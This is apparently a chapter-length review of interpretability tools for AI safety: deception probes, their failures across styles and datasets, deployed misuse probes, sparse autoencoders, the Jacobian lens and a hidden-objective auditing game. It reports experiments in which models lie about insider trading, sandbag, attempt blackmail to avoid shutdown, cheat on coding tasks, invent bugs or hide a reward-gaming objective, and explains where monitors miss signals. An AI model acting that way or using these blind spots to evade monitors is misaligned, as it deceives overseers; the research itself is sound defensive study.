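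Labels are a further difficulty, because in the grid they were missing at random and never wrong, whereas a successful lie would probably be labelled "honest". SGTM switches off the reserved weights for text labelled harmless, so those weights could not absorb the lie, and the rest of the network would learn it. Developers could leave doubtful answers unlabelled and rely on absorption, but they would still need enough detected lies to start the process. Cloud and colleagues also suggest keeping a confined part in the model and monitoring it, since strong activity there would indicate that the model was using the capability.

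## Can a monitor detect deception when no one part of the network represents it?

Ordinary models have no confined part that a monitor could watch for deception, so researchers usually train a linear probe on the activations of a whole layer. Spreading a concept over many neurons does little to hinder a probe. Establishing what the probe has learned to detect is harder, because "deception" may cover several different states of a model and researchers have few examples they can label with confidence.

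### From activations to an alarm

To train a probe, researchers run the model on texts that they have labelled honest or deceptive and record the activations. For an activation vector h, the probe calculates

p = σ(w · h + b)

where w contains one learned number for each dimension of the layer, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to minimise −log p on deceptive examples and −log(1 − p) on honest ones. The language model itself stays the same.

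The simplest way to score a whole response is to average w · h + b over its tokens. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, but a monitor in use needs one to decide when to raise an alarm. The choice of threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless requests that resemble attacks.

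### One hundred weak signals

Suppose that 100 neurons each respond slightly more strongly when a model is being deceptive. For each neuron, the averages for honest and deceptive cases differ by 0.2 standard deviations, and the noise is normally distributed and independent of the noise in the other neurons. If a probe adds up n of these neurons, the difference between the averages grows n times but the noise grows only √n times. The separation d, in standard deviations, and the AUROC are then

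d = 0.2 · √n

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

| Neurons available to the probe | Separation d | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 1.41 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 0.92 |

A single neuron is almost useless, but all 100 together make a fairly good detector. A probe that missed half of them would still reach an AUROC of 0.84. Deleting the signal would be much harder than detecting it, because deleting 90 of the neurons still leaves an AUROC of 0.67.

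Independent noise is a favourable assumption. If the noise in every pair has a correlation of 0.1, the AUROC for all 100 neurons together drops to 0.67, and adding more neurons of the same kind hardly helps.

Even an AUROC of 0.92 may not be enough when deception is rare. At a threshold that flags 1 per cent of honest responses, the 100-neuron probe would catch only 37 per cent of deceptive ones. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, a million responses would produce 37 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

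### Training on an instruction to lie

The best-known deception probes come from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and uses a version of it. Each training example consists of a system prompt, which sets up the model's role before a conversation, and a simple statement of fact. The prompt tells the model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one. The researchers pair each statement with both prompts and train the probe to tell which prompt came before it. Natarajan and colleagues leave out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe cannot learn from whether the completed statement is true.

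Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested their probes on more realistic deception. In one scenario, a model acting as a trading bot makes a trade based on inside information and has to answer its manager's questions about it. In another, it sandbags, meaning it deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports that the probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. This is impressive for probes trained on simple facts, but *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) notes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues themselves warned that such probes were not yet robust. Later researchers found that the probes often raise false alarms on fiction and role-play.

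Natarajan and colleagues applied the method to Gemma 2, an open model with nine billion weights, and tested it on ten datasets, where the average AUROC was only 0.689. They then wrote new pairs of prompts, each describing one kind of deception, such as concealment, bluffing or lying under pressure, and trained a probe on each pair. The table compares the original probe with the best of these specialised probes on five of the datasets. MASK is a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict beliefs it expresses in other contexts.

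| Test dataset | General probe (AUROC) | Best specialised probe (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game (lying on instruction) | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, doubling down on known facts | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |

Across all ten datasets, the best specialised probes averaged 0.797. Natarajan and colleagues picked them after seeing the test results, so this is an upper estimate of what a developer could achieve by choosing in advance. They also used separate examples to select a single probe for all ten datasets, which averaged 0.721.

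They also trained about 2,000 probes with different prompts, facts, layers and choices of tokens. The pair of prompts explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in the probes' scores, while the layer explained 2.7 per cent. The layer a probe reads therefore seems to matter much less than the contrast it was trained on. When Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on part of each test dataset and tested it on the rest, it scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Almost every dataset thus contains a signal that a linear probe can read, although some of that signal may come from features unrelated to deception.

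*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports that a probe in a small model, trained on true and false answers about history, scored 1.000 on geography and science. But each subject had only 12 facts, and Nyoma acknowledges that the probe may have detected the template that all the lies shared. The test also didn't cover other kinds of deception.

### Changes of style and kind

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested four Gemma 3 models with between 1 and 27 billion weights. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to lie. Probes that read the last token of the response reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on every model.

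Kumar then asked the models to answer in eight different styles, including those of a pirate, a robot and an academic. The average AUROC over the eight styles fell to 0.65 for the smallest model, 0.76 for the 4-billion-weight model, 0.61 for the 12-billion-weight model and 0.49 for the largest. According to Kumar, larger models follow a style instruction more completely, and this overwrites the features the probe had relied on.

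Training on varied styles helped, but in the largest model most of the apparent recovery came with a change of layer. Kumar added examples in four of the styles to the training data and tested the new probes on the other four. The average AUROC was 0.979 for the 4-billion-weight model and 0.983 for the largest. However, the new probe for the largest model used layer 34, whereas the original test had used layer 27. At layer 34, a probe without the extra training already averaged 0.921 on the same four styles, so the varied training added a worthwhile but smaller gain of about 0.06. The collapse at layer 27 is therefore weak evidence that large models are especially hard to monitor.

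Training a probe on different styles does not make it work across different kinds of deception. Kumar trained probes on the factual questions, on role-play and on MASK, then tested each on all three. The table gives the AUROCs for the largest model.

| Trained on | Tested on factual questions | Tested on role-play | Tested on MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
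| MASK | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Each probe was nearly perfect on its own dataset and mostly poor on the others. Retraining each probe at the layer that worked best for the other dataset did not raise the average, so the choice of layer was not the main cause of the poor transfer. The size of the gap is less certain, because the original probes average 0.60 on other datasets in Kumar's summary of this check, but the six scores in the table average 0.42.

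Kumar also concludes that deception is not a single direction, partly because a probe limited to the direction in which activations vary most scored only 0.61 to 0.80, while a probe that could use the top five directions of variation scored at least 0.91. This evidence does not support the conclusion, because every linear probe uses a single direction, w, and the unrestricted probes scored at least 0.998 on the same data. The result shows only that the useful direction is not the one with the most variation. The poor transfer between datasets is better evidence against one direction for all deception, and it resembles the earlier finding that different kinds of refusal have different directions.

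These probes also may not detect deception at all. In 29 to 41 per cent of the cases where Kumar told a model to lie about a fact, it gave the correct answer anyway. The probe separated these cases from honest ones as well as it separated real lies, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 for both. It had apparently learned to detect the instruction to deceive. Kumar points out that this signal could still indicate an intention to deceive, which might be worth monitoring. But these experiments do not show what the probe would do if a model deceived without being instructed to.

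### Scores far below chance

Some of the AUROCs above are well below 0.5. Those probes rank honest examples above deceptive ones more consistently than chance would allow, so their scores must contain information that distinguishes the two. An AUROC of 0.15 means that a random deceptive example scores above a random honest one only 15 per cent of the time. Reversing the sign of every score changes an AUROC of a to 1 − a, so this probe would have an AUROC of 0.85.

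Jayabahu shows how a probe can end up with the wrong sign. In a simple game, a model's system prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. A version of Gemma 2 received rewards for telling allies the truth and lying to rivals, until it lied to rivals every time. Jayabahu trained a probe only on conversations with allies to read the true bit, then tested it on conversations with rivals. At the final layer, its AUROC averaged 0.006 over three separately trained models.

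One might conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth from the probe. The table shows another explanation.

| Who is asking | True bit | Answer that earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

With allies, the true bit and the rewarded answer are always the same, so the training data cannot determine which of them the probe learns to read. With rivals they are always opposite. A probe that reads the rewarded answer will then give high scores when the true bit is 0, and its AUROC for the truth will be close to zero. For any probe trained on allies alone, the two AUROCs on rivals must add up to 1:

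AUROC(true bit) + AUROC(rewarded answer) = 1

The probe that scored 0.006 for the true bit therefore scored 0.994 for the rewarded answer.

A probe with its sign reversed would be wrong about allies, so it would not be a usable monitor. Jayabahu instead trained new probes on conversations with both allies and rivals, so that only the true bit matched the labels throughout. These probes scored 1.000 on rivals in all three models. They were not just reversed versions of the old probes, which would have a cosine of −1 with the originals. In four reward-trained models, the cosine between the old and new probes' directions was 0.53 to 0.59.

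The mixed training set was about twice as large, so part of the improvement may have come from the extra data. A more important limitation is that the prompt contains the bit, so the probe may have read a stored copy of it. In another version of the game, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A mixed probe was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which suggests that it read something the model had computed. Jayabahu ran this test on a model instructed to deceive, because reward training never produced reliable deception on this version.

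The usual check on a probe may not reveal the problem. Jayabahu compared two Llama 3.1 probes that were both perfectly accurate on new conversations with allies. On the same conversations with rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. A developer with only honest examples would have had no reason to prefer the second.

A perfect score also doesn't mean that the model uses the direction the probe found. When Jayabahu added the mixed probe's direction to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma model, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. This matters to someone trying to change the behaviour, but a monitor can use any signal that reliably accompanies deception.

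Jayabahu does not claim that the same ambiguity caused the low scores in the other studies. Reversing Kumar's 0.15 would give a fairly good detector for that dataset, but reversing Natarajan and colleagues' 0.374 would give only 0.626. In either case, someone would need labelled examples of deception to know that the sign was wrong.

### What counts as an example of deception?

Such examples are hard to obtain. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. Researchers must therefore know something about what the model believes and is trying to do before they can label a response as strategic deception.

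One obstacle to detecting deception is that deceptive behaviour can be a learned reflex. A dog that doesn't need the toilet may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before, with no idea of what its owner believes. An experimenter could test whether the dog is responding to the owner's beliefs by seeing whether it gives up when the owner is clearly sceptical. Similarly, a model that has learned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may not be trying to mislead her. Researchers can change what the listener seems to know and see whether the model adapts, but they have to investigate each behaviour separately.

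It is also unclear whether role-play counts as deception. In one MASK scenario, a secret service agent has to tell the President whether classified documents are safe after a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely said they were, but it also described its rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who would probably write such prompts, it often answered that it was an AI researcher or engineer. An actor who says false things on stage is not deceiving the audience, and the same may be true of a model that recognises a scenario as fiction. The insider-trading test has the same problem, because its prompt gives the model an elaborate role as a trading bot.

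Finally, a prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company. They found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise, but easy when the prompt told it to "pretend". If the first prompt really changed Gemini's belief about its identity, its claim to be Qwen was false but sincere, and a good deception detector should not flag it.

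Researchers could label a model's answers as honest or deceptive by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Smith and colleagues accept this method for current models, which usually have to write out a complicated plan to carry it out. But it would label deception as honest whenever the chain of thought didn't mention it, so researchers couldn't tell whether a detector would catch such cases. They could instead train a model to hold a known belief and then lie about it, but they would still have to check that the model holds the belief. Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about agents that use tools, because an agent's actions can contradict what it says.

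Even with perfect labels, a probe needs something that all the examples have in common inside the network. Smith and colleagues compare deception to a tactic in chess. A program that searches through possible moves may often make discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent could notice the pattern, but the program need not contain anything that represents discovered attacks, because each one may come from a separate search. If strategic deception arises this way, no direction would represent it, and more training data would not help a probe find one. Smith and colleagues present this as a possibility and do not think current language models work exactly like this.

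### Knowing falsehoods

One way to make labelling easier is to detect any statement that the model believes is false, whatever its reason for making it. Smith and colleagues discuss this option and warn that it still requires knowing what the model believes. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by training on falsehoods that the conversation exposes, such as when a tool reports that a test failed and the model then tells the user that it passed.

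The dataset has 163,016 transcripts in 28 groups, balanced between transcripts with and without such falsehoods. An estimated 0.74 per cent of the labels are wrong. The largest probe is a small transformer that reads six layers and all the tokens in the last exchange, so it can use signals spread across both layers and text. Performance improved with more training data.

They tested the probes on agents that carried out a legitimate task and, in some runs, a hidden task the user had not requested. After each step, they asked whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, supplied the answers "Yes" and "No" in turn, and compared the probe's scores for the two. On the SHADE-Arena benchmark, the probes had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that monitored only the agent's visible actions. On BashArena, the AUROCs were 0.980 and 0.976. The probes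 also cost far less to run.

The agents had been instructed to carry out the hidden tasks, so Kumar's concern that a probe might detect only the instruction applies here. Hollinsworth and colleagues partly addressed this by labelling an agent's steps as honest until it began its hidden task. A probe that detected only the instruction would raise false alarms on those steps. But the AUROC also includes runs with no hidden task, which are easier to tell apart from deceptive steps. The advantage over text monitors is small, and the comparison excludes monitors that can read the agent's reasoning.

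In a harder test, two models with different hidden goals both denied having one particular goal. Only one was lying, and the text gave no clue to which. The probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995. At its usual threshold, it caught 94 per cent of the lies and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the honest denials. This is good evidence that a probe can detect something a text monitor cannot, although the researchers already knew which goal to ask about.

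Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that their training data is largely artificial and that only 5.5 per cent of it contains reasoning. Results from agents that deceive without being told to would be more convincing. Models can also be made to defeat probes, so a low score would not prove that a model was honest.

### Probes in deployed systems

Kramár and colleagues describe activation probes that Google has used in public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyber-attacks. The probes read the model's activations while it processes the user's prompt, and do not test whether the model's answer is honest. Security experts can label many of these requests from their text, so the developers avoid most of the difficulties with belief and intention. Kramár and colleagues also cite work by Cunningham and colleagues, part of which Anthropic published in 2025, that found probes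 promising for detecting misuse and jailbreaks.

Probes are attractive for monitoring because the model already computes the activations they use. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as using a language model to check each prompt. Their main difficulty was the length of the prompts. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, and an attack may occupy only a small part of the prompt. If 1,000 attack tokens each score 5 and 900,000 tokens of ordinary code each score −1, the average score is about −0.99, almost the same as for harmless code. Using the highest score in the prompt avoids this dilution, but gives a long harmless prompt many more chances to raise a false alarm.

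The table shows both effects in Google's tests. The selected probe processes each activation with a small network. It then calculates weighted averages over groups of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest.

| Detector | False alarms, long harmless prompts | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | Missed attacks, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
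| Linear probe, highest running average | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| Selected probe | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

The selected probe was about as good as the language model on short attacks and better on long ones, even though it was trained only on short prompts. It missed about twice as many attacks that developed over several turns as the language model did. When another model disguised the attacks as stories, the probe missed 42 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21 per cent. Combining the two gave the best results. The probe classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8 per cent, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This gave a lower overall error than either detector alone, although the margins of error were wide.

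## Do sparse autoencoders recover the concepts that safety work needs?

An auditor has no labelled examples to train a probe on, but can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without them. An SAE is a second network that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, called features, each of which should ideally represent one concept. If this worked perfectly, every concept would have exactly one feature, and an auditor could read through the list of features.

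### How an SAE works

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector h into a list of feature activations f, usually much longer than h, and the decoder tries to rebuild h from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc · h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec · f + b_dec

The matrices W and the constants b are learned. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so the rebuilt vector ĥ is a sum of feature directions, weighted by how active each feature is. Training minimises

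L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes the features' total activation, which pushes most activations to zero. The decoder's columns have length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns to compensate. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the most active features.

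Features have no labels after training. To label one, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active, and a person or another language model describes what the texts have in common. They can also check which words the feature makes the model more likely to write. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature with a label about numeric constraints and ranges. It is active on phrases such as "strictly positive" and "restricted by a half-plane", and the words most closely linked to it are forms of "limit".

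A label based on the text that activates a feature may not describe what the model uses the feature for. A feature labelled "deception" might activate on stories about con artists but not when the model itself misleads a user.

### Are features cleaner than neurons?

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) compared the neurons of Gemma-2-2B with the features of two SAEs trained on it, one with about 16,000 features and the other with about 65,000. The test data were words and texts in known categories, such as nouns and verbs. For each category, the researchers listed the 80 units with the highest average activation, then calculated what share of all the listed units appeared in every list. For four parts of speech, this share was about 38 per cent for neurons and 18 per cent for the smaller SAE's features. The larger SAE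 had less overlap on all five datasets.

Some units may be on every list only because they are active on almost any text. A unit can also respond to two categories at clearly different strengths, so Fereidouni and colleagues calculated a finer measure as well:

separability = √(JSD / log₂ k)

Here k is the number of categories, and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the distribution of a unit's activations differs across categories. The score is 0 if the unit responds to all categories alike and 1 if its responses to different categories never overlap. The table gives the average over all units.

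| Units | Parts of speech | Named entities | News topics | Encyclopedia topics | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.343 | 0.308 | 0.366 | 0.405 | 0.322 |
| SAE, 16,000 features | 0.539 | 0.581 | 0.650 | 0.621 | 0.431 |
| SAE, 65,000 features | 0.600 | 0.621 | 0.709 | 0.680 | 0.446 |

The SAEs separated the categories better on every dataset, but the gain was smallest for emotions, arguably the category closest to something like deception. The score may also overstate how well large dictionaries separate the categories, because it gives a 1 to any unit that is active for only one category, and a rarely active feature can meet that condition by chance.

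Fereidouni and colleagues then tried to remove one category from the model's activations without harming the others. When they switched the relevant units off completely, SAE features gave better results than neurons in only 19 of 40 comparisons. Their own method weakens each activation x according to the probability p that it came from the unwanted category:

x′ = (1 − p) · x

With this method, SAE features beat neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. The features therefore still carried several concepts each, which could be told apart only by how strongly the feature activated.

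### Four ways a dictionary can mislead

The loss rewards accurate, short descriptions, and the shortest description may not be the one the model uses. Suppose a layer represents deception by a unit vector g, and adds a perpendicular unit vector s when the deception concerns insider trading. An SAE with one feature for g and one for s must activate both at 1 to describe a lie about insider trading, for a penalty of 2λ. An SAE with a feature for the combined direction (g + s)/√2 can describe the same lie with that one feature, at an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ.

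To make this saving, the SAE has to keep the general deception feature inactive whenever the combined one is active. The encoder can do this by computing (g − s) · h for the general feature, which gives 1 for other lies and 0 for lies about insider trading. This is an example of absorption, in which a general feature is inactive where a more specific one is active. An auditor who watched the "deception" feature would see it respond to most lies and might never learn that it misses lies about insider trading.

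Splitting follows from the same arithmetic, because a larger dictionary has room for more combined features. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes with six features, three for colours and three for shapes. An SAE with a larger dictionary might instead learn nine, one for each coloured shape. In the extreme case, it could learn a separate feature for every text in its training data and reconstruct them all without explaining anything. A larger SAE can likewise replace a single "deception" feature with separate ones for false test results, bluffs in card games and flattery. Ablating one of these would leave the rest of the deception in place, and an auditor who found only the card-game feature would probably think it harmless.

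SAEs with nearly the same loss can learn different dictionaries, and the random starting weights help determine which one a run learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the starting weights. Only about 30 per cent of the features were shared between runs. One run might therefore produce a general deception feature where another produces a few narrow ones. A concept's absence from one dictionary is only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

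Finally, an SAE leaves part of the activation unexplained. If a concept is present with strength a, and its direction does not overlap with other features, the SAE does best by choosing the f that minimises (a − f)² + λf. The solution is

f = a − λ/2, or 0 if a is below λ/2

With a sparsity penalty of λ = 0.5, a concept of strength 1 gets an activation of 0.75, while one of strength 0.2 gets 0. A faint sign of deception would therefore be part of the reconstruction error, and no feature would represent it.

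### Features compared with probes

An SAE cannot add information to the activations and can lose some, so when labels are available, it helps only if its features are easier to learn from than the original activations. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this in 2025 by training probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Probes that used SAE features did not beat plain linear probes, and they did worse on kinds of prompt that were missing from their training data. On those prompts, linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse than probes trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had lost some of the relevant information.

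Auditors would not have those labels, so they would have to rely on the features' names. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) tested such names using a social deduction game in which models gain by lying about their role. Features with automatically generated names about deception were rarely active when the models lied, and steering with more than 100 of them failed to stop the lying. In a separate test on insider trading, the overall pattern of feature activations differed between deceptive and compliant answers. The features seem to have contained useful information that their names did not indicate.

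### Is there a complete list to find?

Better training might correct splitting and absorption, but only if the strong feature hypothesis is true. This hypothesis holds that everything a network computes with is a direction, and that each direction has one meaning a person can understand in isolation. If so, a large enough catalogue of directions would describe the model completely, and developers could check every entry for danger. The evidence so far supports only the weaker claim that some concepts are directions.

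One reason to doubt the strong version is that concepts have no natural size. "Dog" could be one concept or a combination of breeds, and "deception" could be one concept or a combination of white lies, bluffs and misleading omissions. If there is no correct level of detail, there is no correct list of concepts, and how finely to split them is a matter of convenience.

Even a variable that a model actually uses in its computation may mean nothing to someone who reads only the texts that activate it. A program that repeats a step several times needs a counter, but the counter corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. It makes sense only to someone who knows the rest of the program. If a language model uses such variables, the usual labelling procedure, which relies on activating texts, will give them misleading names or none.

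A deeper objection is that a system can have knowledge without storing it explicitly, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued. A chess player may always move knights correctly because many habits work together, with the rule stated nowhere. Bacteria behave in ways that help them reproduce, but nothing inside them represents reproduction as a goal. A model could pursue a hidden objective in the same way, and every feature a sparse autoencoder finds in it might then be correctly labelled and harmless, with none representing the objective. Smith and colleagues raise a version of this worry when they suggest that strategic deception might arise from search and have no direction of its own.

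These arguments show that a complete list of features may not exist, but not that current models represent deception or hidden goals only implicitly. Researchers have found directions for refusal and several personality traits, so models do represent some safety-relevant concepts explicitly. An auditor can also use a partial list as a source of hypotheses. An unexpected feature can help the auditor decide what to ask the model or which training data to search, and the auditor can then test the hypothesis by other means, as some teams did in a 2025 auditing game. An incomplete list becomes dangerous when a developer treats the absence of a suspicious feature as proof of safety.

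### Words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues avoid the labelling problem by starting from words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, assigns a direction in each layer to every token in the model's vocabulary, so each direction comes with a name. They take a small change in the activations at layer ℓ and calculate how it would affect the model's final layer, both at the same position in the text and at later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 texts:

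J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t), for t′ ≥ t

Here t is the position of the change and t′ is the position where its effect is measured. To read an activation h, the method multiplies it by J_ℓ, normalises the result and applies the model's final step, which scores every token. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to output at some point. Averaging over many texts separates this general tendency from what the model is about to output in any one context.

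Gurnee and colleagues mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. In 50 prompts that required a similar hidden step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time.

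For a typical concept, a combination of 16 lens directions, each corresponding to a word, accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance in the model's representation. In an experiment where the model silently chose something and then named it, swapping this part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the rest did so in only 5 per cent of trials, with both changes scaled to the same size. An SAE could therefore reconstruct nine-tenths of the variance and still miss most of what determined the model's answer.

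### One shared copy, and others elsewhere

Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a single swap of "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. It argues that at most one answer would have changed if the model kept a separate copy of the country concept for each kind of question. The result is good evidence of a shared representation for countries, but it does not extend to every subject. Swaps involving countries succeeded in 42 of 48 trials, while those involving relations between numbers succeeded in none of 48. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the total number of successes across all subjects from 76 to 101 of 192.

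The model also represented the concept outside the shared copy. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the shared copy. The model then said the language was French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so the information that the text was Spanish must have reached the writing process by another route. Removing a concept from the lens would therefore not delete it from the model, although reading it there might still reveal a great deal for monitoring.

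Gurnee and colleagues compared the lens with an SAE of about a million features by checking which features pointed mainly towards a few words. After they excluded features that simply trigger the next word, those that did so made up at most about 15 per cent of the dictionary. Many of the features that pointed to no particular words did routine work, such as marking the first digit of a page range in a citation. An auditor reading an entire dictionary would spend much of their time on features like these.

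### What the lens shows about misbehaviour

In one test, Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and discovered that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". Gurnee and colleagues removed the lens directions for words indicating that the model recognised the scenario as artificial. The share of runs in which it said that it was being tested fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. The removed directions had evidently helped to prevent blackmail, though in most runs the model still refused for ethical reasons.

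They also examined models with deliberately trained flaws. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks. When it was given ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of its answers. The lens showed almost none of these words in a normal model. But the words were already common after the model had trained on documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat, so they may partly reflect those documents rather than an intention to cheat.

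Another model had a hidden objective, to give answers that suit the supposed biases of the systems that score them. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" even on unrelated questions, and never did so in the comparison model. An auditor needs clues like this, but Gurnee and colleagues knew the objective and counted those two words. An auditor who didn't know the objective might have overlooked them among ordinary words such as "assistant" and "prompt".

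A list of words also does not show how the words relate to each other. "Fake" appeared when Sonnet 4.5 recognised a staged scenario, when Claude Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results, and when Claude Opus 4.6 decided to invent a software bug and report it as real. An auditor could not have told from the word alone whether it applied to something the model had been shown, as in the first two cases, or to something the model was making up, as in the last.

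The lens is also limited to concepts with one-token names. "Blackmail" appears only as the fragment "black", and a plan with no short name might not appear in a recognisable form. Gurnee and colleagues built a version that covers about 12,700 common words, including some longer than one token, but it sometimes shows the final answer too early, in place of the intermediate steps.

A more serious gap is that the lens can miss information the model uses without preparing to talk about it. When the model read sentences in the past tense, a linear probe for tense responded strongly, but "past" ranked far down the lens's list. No numbers appeared in the lens when the model broke lines of text at the right width, but they did appear when it had to report the width. Gurnee and colleagues warn that training could make a harmful behaviour equally automatic, and they do not consider the lens sufficient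 for monitoring. If training made deception so automatic that the model no longer needed an intermediate step it could put into words, the lens might show nothing unusual.

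## Can auditors find a hidden objective by looking inside a model?

An alignment audit is a systematic investigation of whether a model has undesired objectives or conceals some of its behaviour. An objective is harder to look for than a fact. Developers can find out whether a model knows when the World Health Organization was founded by asking it. An objective shows only in the model's choices across many situations, and each choice usually has an innocent explanation. For example, a chatbot might add chocolate to savoury recipes, quote the population of every country it mentions and urge its users to vote. These could be three unrelated habits. If they have a common cause, the auditor has to guess what it is and then predict what the model will do in a situation nobody has tried.

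The objective may also exist only as a tendency to behave in a certain way, with no representation of its own inside the model. Even if it is represented, the auditor has no labelled examples to train a probe on. Nobody knows the true objectives of a released model, so researchers test auditing methods on model organisms, which are models they have trained to have a known flaw.

### The auditing game

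Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. The objective concerned errors in reward models. Chatbots learn partly from the scores of a reward model, a second network that imitates human judgements of their answers. If the reward model makes systematic errors, a chatbot can learn to exploit them. The researchers invented 52 such errors, or "biases". One was that reward models give high scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even recipes for omelettes.

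They first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on artificial documents that presented the 52 biases as real. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them, and it went on to exploit the remaining five as well. Learning 47 separate habits would not explain this, because the only thing connecting the 52 behaviours was the claim that reward models score them highly. The researchers concluded that the model had a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly. At first it readily admitted this, so they also trained it to hide the reason for its behaviour, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

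The four teams did not know how the researchers had trained the model. Their access to the model and its training data varied, and one team had no access to the data. After a period of open investigation, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the model's other behaviours with the same cause.

Three teams gave the right explanation and identified the 52 biases. The team without training data failed. The teams' tactics included asking the model to rate its own personality, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also wrote the first words of its private notes for it, after which it sometimes revealed that it was avoiding any mention of reward models. The breakthrough was finding the small part of the training data that described the biases. A team could then read the list in these documents, or ask the model for all the information it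 had on the biases of reward models.

As Anthropic acknowledges, a small set of documents may not explain a real flaw, so most real audits would be harder. Four teams are also too few to establish which methods work best, because the team that failed may have differed from the others in ways other than its access to data.

### What the sparse autoencoder added

One researcher on the best-performing team used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find the revealing documents in 90 minutes. The team gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the SAE features that activated. One of these features was also active on training documents about the biases of reward models. At first, this seemed to be a way to extract knowledge that the model would not reveal.

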